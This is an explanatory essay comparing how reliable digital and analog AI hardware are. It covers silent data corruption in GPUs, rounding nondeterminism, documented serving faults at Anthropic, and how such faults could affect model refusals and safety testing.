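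## How stable copied digital weights are in practice

A digital model's weights can stay exactly the same for decades, but the system that runs them is less stable. Processors sometimes miscalculate, rounding varies with the load on a server, and serving software has bugs.

### Why a stored bit does not drift

A digital memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the circuit that reads it only checks whether the cell's voltage is above or below a threshold. Suppose 0 volts stands for 0, 1 volt stands for 1, and the threshold is 0.5 volts. If a cell holding a 1 leaks down to 0.8 volts, the next refresh reads a 1 and sets the cell back to 1 volt, which removes the error completely. The same thing happens whenever the computer copies the bit.

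An analog cell has no such threshold, so each copy inherits the earlier errors and adds its own. If each copy adds an independent error of 1%, the total error is about 3% after ten generations and 10% after a hundred.

Occasionally a bit crosses the threshold, for example when a cosmic-ray particle strikes the chip. Error-correcting codes can repair such flips by storing extra check bits. A simple Hamming code stores four data bits and three check bits in positions numbered 1 to 7. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4, and each makes the number of 1s in its group even. The data 1011 is stored as 0110011. If position 6 then flips, the memory holds 0110001.

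| Group | Positions in the group | Number of 1s as stored | Number of 1s after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 2 | 1 |

Groups 2 and 4 now have odd counts. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the flipped bit, so the memory flips that bit back.

This small code cannot correct two flips at once. Server memory usually has an extra check bit, which can detect a double error but not correct it. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of GPUs (the processors that run most large AI models), describes how the hardware then replaces the bad row of memory or ends the affected program. The study recorded one memory error per 26,000 hours of running a server, compared with one error per 800 hours in the rest of the GPU hardware. But the comparison leaves out memory errors that the GPU failed to contain, which were the most common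 type.

A checksum shows whether a file is identical to the one that passed the tests. The widely used SHA-256 method reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and an accidentally damaged file has only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of giving the same result. Such damage does happen. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes a six-month study at CERN, the physics laboratory, which wrote 97 petabytes to 3,000 machines and found 500 errors. At that rate, about 1 in 12,000 copies of a 16-gigabyte model would contain an error. An operator who finds a mismatch can delete the copy and fetch another.

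### Chips that miscalculate

Even when the weight file is correct, a defective processor can return a wrong result without raising an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centers cause silent data corruption. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms, and the true rates are higher because tests miss some defects. Meta (2025) also reports about one fault per thousand devices.

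In Google's tests, the median defective AI accelerator gave a wrong output only about once per 45 days of checked running time. By these figures, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would have about 16 defective ones, which together would produce a wrong output about every three days.

Reports from real training runs roughly agree with this. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Both figures are probably too low, since they include only errors that someone noticed.

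Defective chips are hard to find. On one large Google platform, a few days of testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Part of the difficulty is that an error can depend on what the processor was doing just beforehand. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) showed in *ITHICA* that a defective processor can run the same instruction twice on the same inputs and get different results. Only one of the 100 defective servers they analyzed produced errors in tests that used a single instruction.

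It is unclear how many of these faults come from aging. Digital designers leave a timing margin, so a transistor can slow down for years and still switch in time for the next clock tick. As with a leaking memory cell, the slowdown has no effect until it crosses a limit. Mitra and colleagues do not expect end-of-life aging to explain the early failures in Google's fleet, because these chips usually fail long before the end of their expected lives.

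*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters, found a larger role for aging. Testing before deployment caught 25% of the faults, while 40% appeared around a year after deployment. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more of them over time. The vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed resistances in the arithmetic circuits.

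That would closely resemble analog drift, in hardware designed to make such changes harmless. But 40% of 23 is only about nine GPUs, and a fault that appears after a year could still have begun as a hidden manufacturing defect.

### What silent errors do to a language model

An error during training can end up in the saved weights. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. During pre-training, the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) was almost the same on both, but the weights moved steadily further apart.

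They also fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion weights on several question-answering tasks. On one reading test, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%. Nearly all the models from faulty machines scored about the same, although up to 6.2% of their answers differed from the healthy model's. Reshuffling the training data altered 6.7% of the answers, so the faults usually mattered no more than an ordinary choice in training. The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training, producing a model that scored zero.

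The timing of corruption matters for alignment because safety tests on a finished weight file cover any damage from training, but not the analog drift that happens after testing.

Engineers can also catch many errors during training. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into the training of models with up to 1.3 billion weights. When their detector flagged a suspicious update, repeating the latest training step effectively corrected the problem. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that faults in one part of attention, which calculates how relevant words are to each other, caused lasting deviations. Their protection method kept training close to normal and increased running time by 1.65% to 6.76%.

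While a model is running, a single miscalculation affects the answer in progress but does not change the stored weights. A flipped bit in a loaded weight can persist until the processor reloads that weight. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) simulates such flips and warns that they can cause incoherent answers, shifts in meaning and sudden failures.

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it by about 0.6%. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes the weight to roughly 7 × 10³⁶. An error that large will often produce obviously nonsensical output. Small, repeated errors are harder to notice, and Zheng and colleagues found one GPU whose errors were all smaller than 0.001.

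Meta warns that silent errors in service can bypass policies on privacy or integrity, but gives no example. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show whether a model would still refuse the requests it was trained to refuse.

### Different answers from identical weights

Healthy chips can also give different answers from the same weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

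The order in which the software adds numbers depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model was set always to choose the most likely next token, yet it produced 80 different answers.

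All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower, and in a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version with the change took 42 seconds instead of 26.

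The type and number of chips can also affect a model's scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With bfloat16 arithmetic, one 7-billion-weight reasoning model's scores on a math competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the scores did not vary. The competition has only 30 problems, which exaggerates the effect. On 500 other math problems, the standard deviation with bfloat16 was about 1 point.

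Rounding changes an answer when two possible next words are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the most likely word on one setup had a probability of 49.75% there but 46.64% on another setup, where a rival word had 46.65%. If a refusal and a helpful answer were that close, the same harmful prompt could get a refusal on one server and an answer on another. A safety test on one type of chip is therefore slightly weaker evidence of how the model will behave on another type, even with identical weights.

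Unlike drift, this variation does not build up. Every request starts from the same weights, so a five-year-old server varies no more than a new one. Engineers can also remove it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that gives bit-identical results on different types of GPU.

### A documented serving fault

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarizes three faults that lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose poorer output more often than it should have.

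Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to infrastructure bugs alone. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour. It affected about 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

The faults were in the infrastructure, so a checksum of the weights would not have revealed them. Anthropic also took too long to notice them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), users' complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance. Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of hardware, which made the causes harder to trace.

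The published accounts describe poor answers but do not mention weaker refusals. Still, a fault in how a system chooses its words could also disturb the opening words of a refusal. The case shows that a digital model can behave differently for weeks without its weights changing.

### Deliberate changes and a changing world

Operators also change digital systems on purpose, such as by replacing models with newer versions, compressing them to save money, and editing their system prompts. These changes can accidentally make a system worse. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints to three changes in its products, and reported that the system running the models was unaffected. One change limited the length of answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that neither internal tests nor use by Anthropic's own staff had caught any of the three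 problems.

A deliberate change may alter behavior more than a hardware fault would, but the operator can test it before release and, unlike analog drift, undo it exactly.

The world also changes while a model's weights stay fixed. A medical chatbot with unchanged weights may keep recommending a drug after regulators have withdrawn it, and people will invent jailbreaks that the original tests did not include. These problems affect analog and digital systems equally, so they are a reason to repeat safety tests on any old model, but they do not add to the risk specific to aging analog hardware.

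### The two kinds of hardware compared

| Source of change | Size | Does it accumulate? | Shared or peculiar to one device? | Does comparison with a reference copy reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog drift | Usually small per weight, but affects nearly all weights | Yes, until someone rewrites the chip | Average change mostly shared, remaining spread mostly peculiar | Yes, if the chip can read out its weights |
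| Analog wear and circuit faults | From one weight to thousands | Yes, and rewriting does not repair them | Mostly peculiar, unless the design is at fault | Stuck devices, yes; converter faults need a test of outputs |
| Damaged digital file | Often a few bits, but one bit can matter a great deal | Not if the operator checks and replaces files | Shared by every server that loads the damaged file | Yes, with a checksum |
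| Defective digital processor | From negligible to enormous | The defect can worsen, but the file stays intact | Usually peculiar | No; outputs need checking against a healthy chip |
| Rounding and batching | Tiny, but can change an answer | No | Depends on the chip type and server load | No; the weights are identical |
| Digital serving fault | From a few odd characters to a broken service | It lasts until someone fixes it | Shared by every server with the same fault | No; outputs need checking |

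The clearest difference is that an analog chip's weights drift further from the tested version each year. A digital system can have faults at any age, but its weights do not drift this way. The analog chip also has digital parts, such as the circuits that compute attention, so it can suffer silent corruption and serving faults as well as drift.

Comparing outputs is also a much more powerful test on digital hardware. If the software fixes the order of every calculation, two healthy chips of the same type should agree on every bit, so any difference indicates a fault. Zheng and colleagues diagnosed 40 incidents this way, using a system that repeats the exact training steps in which the trouble appeared and compares the results with those from healthy hardware. Standard stress tests had missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

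Analog chips never agree this exactly, so small faults can be hard to distinguish from the normal differences between them. The same is partly true of digital systems that do not fix the order of their calculations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how much variation in that order changes the probabilities of individual tokens, which could help an operator tell ordinary variation from a fault.

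### Whether one fault can reach a whole fleet

One argument for analog hardware is that its faults mostly differ from chip to chip, so they should not affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose each of 1,000 analog chips has an independent 1% chance of developing a fault that makes its model stop refusing harmful requests. On average, ten chips will develop this fault, and the chance that more than 20 will is only about 0.1%. If 1,000 digital servers run the same software instead, and an update has a 1% chance of containing a bug that removes refusals, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 servers will lose them together.

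Both cases average ten failures, so which is safer depends on the kind of danger. Independent faults are better if the worst outcome is every system failing together, for instance in hospitals that all use the same model. They are worse if one unrestrained system is enough to cause a disaster, because the chance that at least one of the 1,000 chips fails is above 99.99%, compared with 1% for the digital fleet.

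Analog faults are also less independent than assumed in this example. Vavelidou and colleagues note that manufacturing defects affect each chip differently, while a design bug affects most or all chips in a batch. Analog chips of one design drift in the same average pattern, and operators may apply the same corrections to them all. Chips that rewrite their weights on the same schedule will approach the end of their endurance at about the same time.

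Heat can also make many chips fail at once. If a cooling fault in a data center raised each analog chip's chance of losing its refusals from 1% to 20%, about 200 of the 1,000 chips would fail together. Using chips of different ages and spreading them across several sites would reduce this risk but would not remove a weakness in their shared design.
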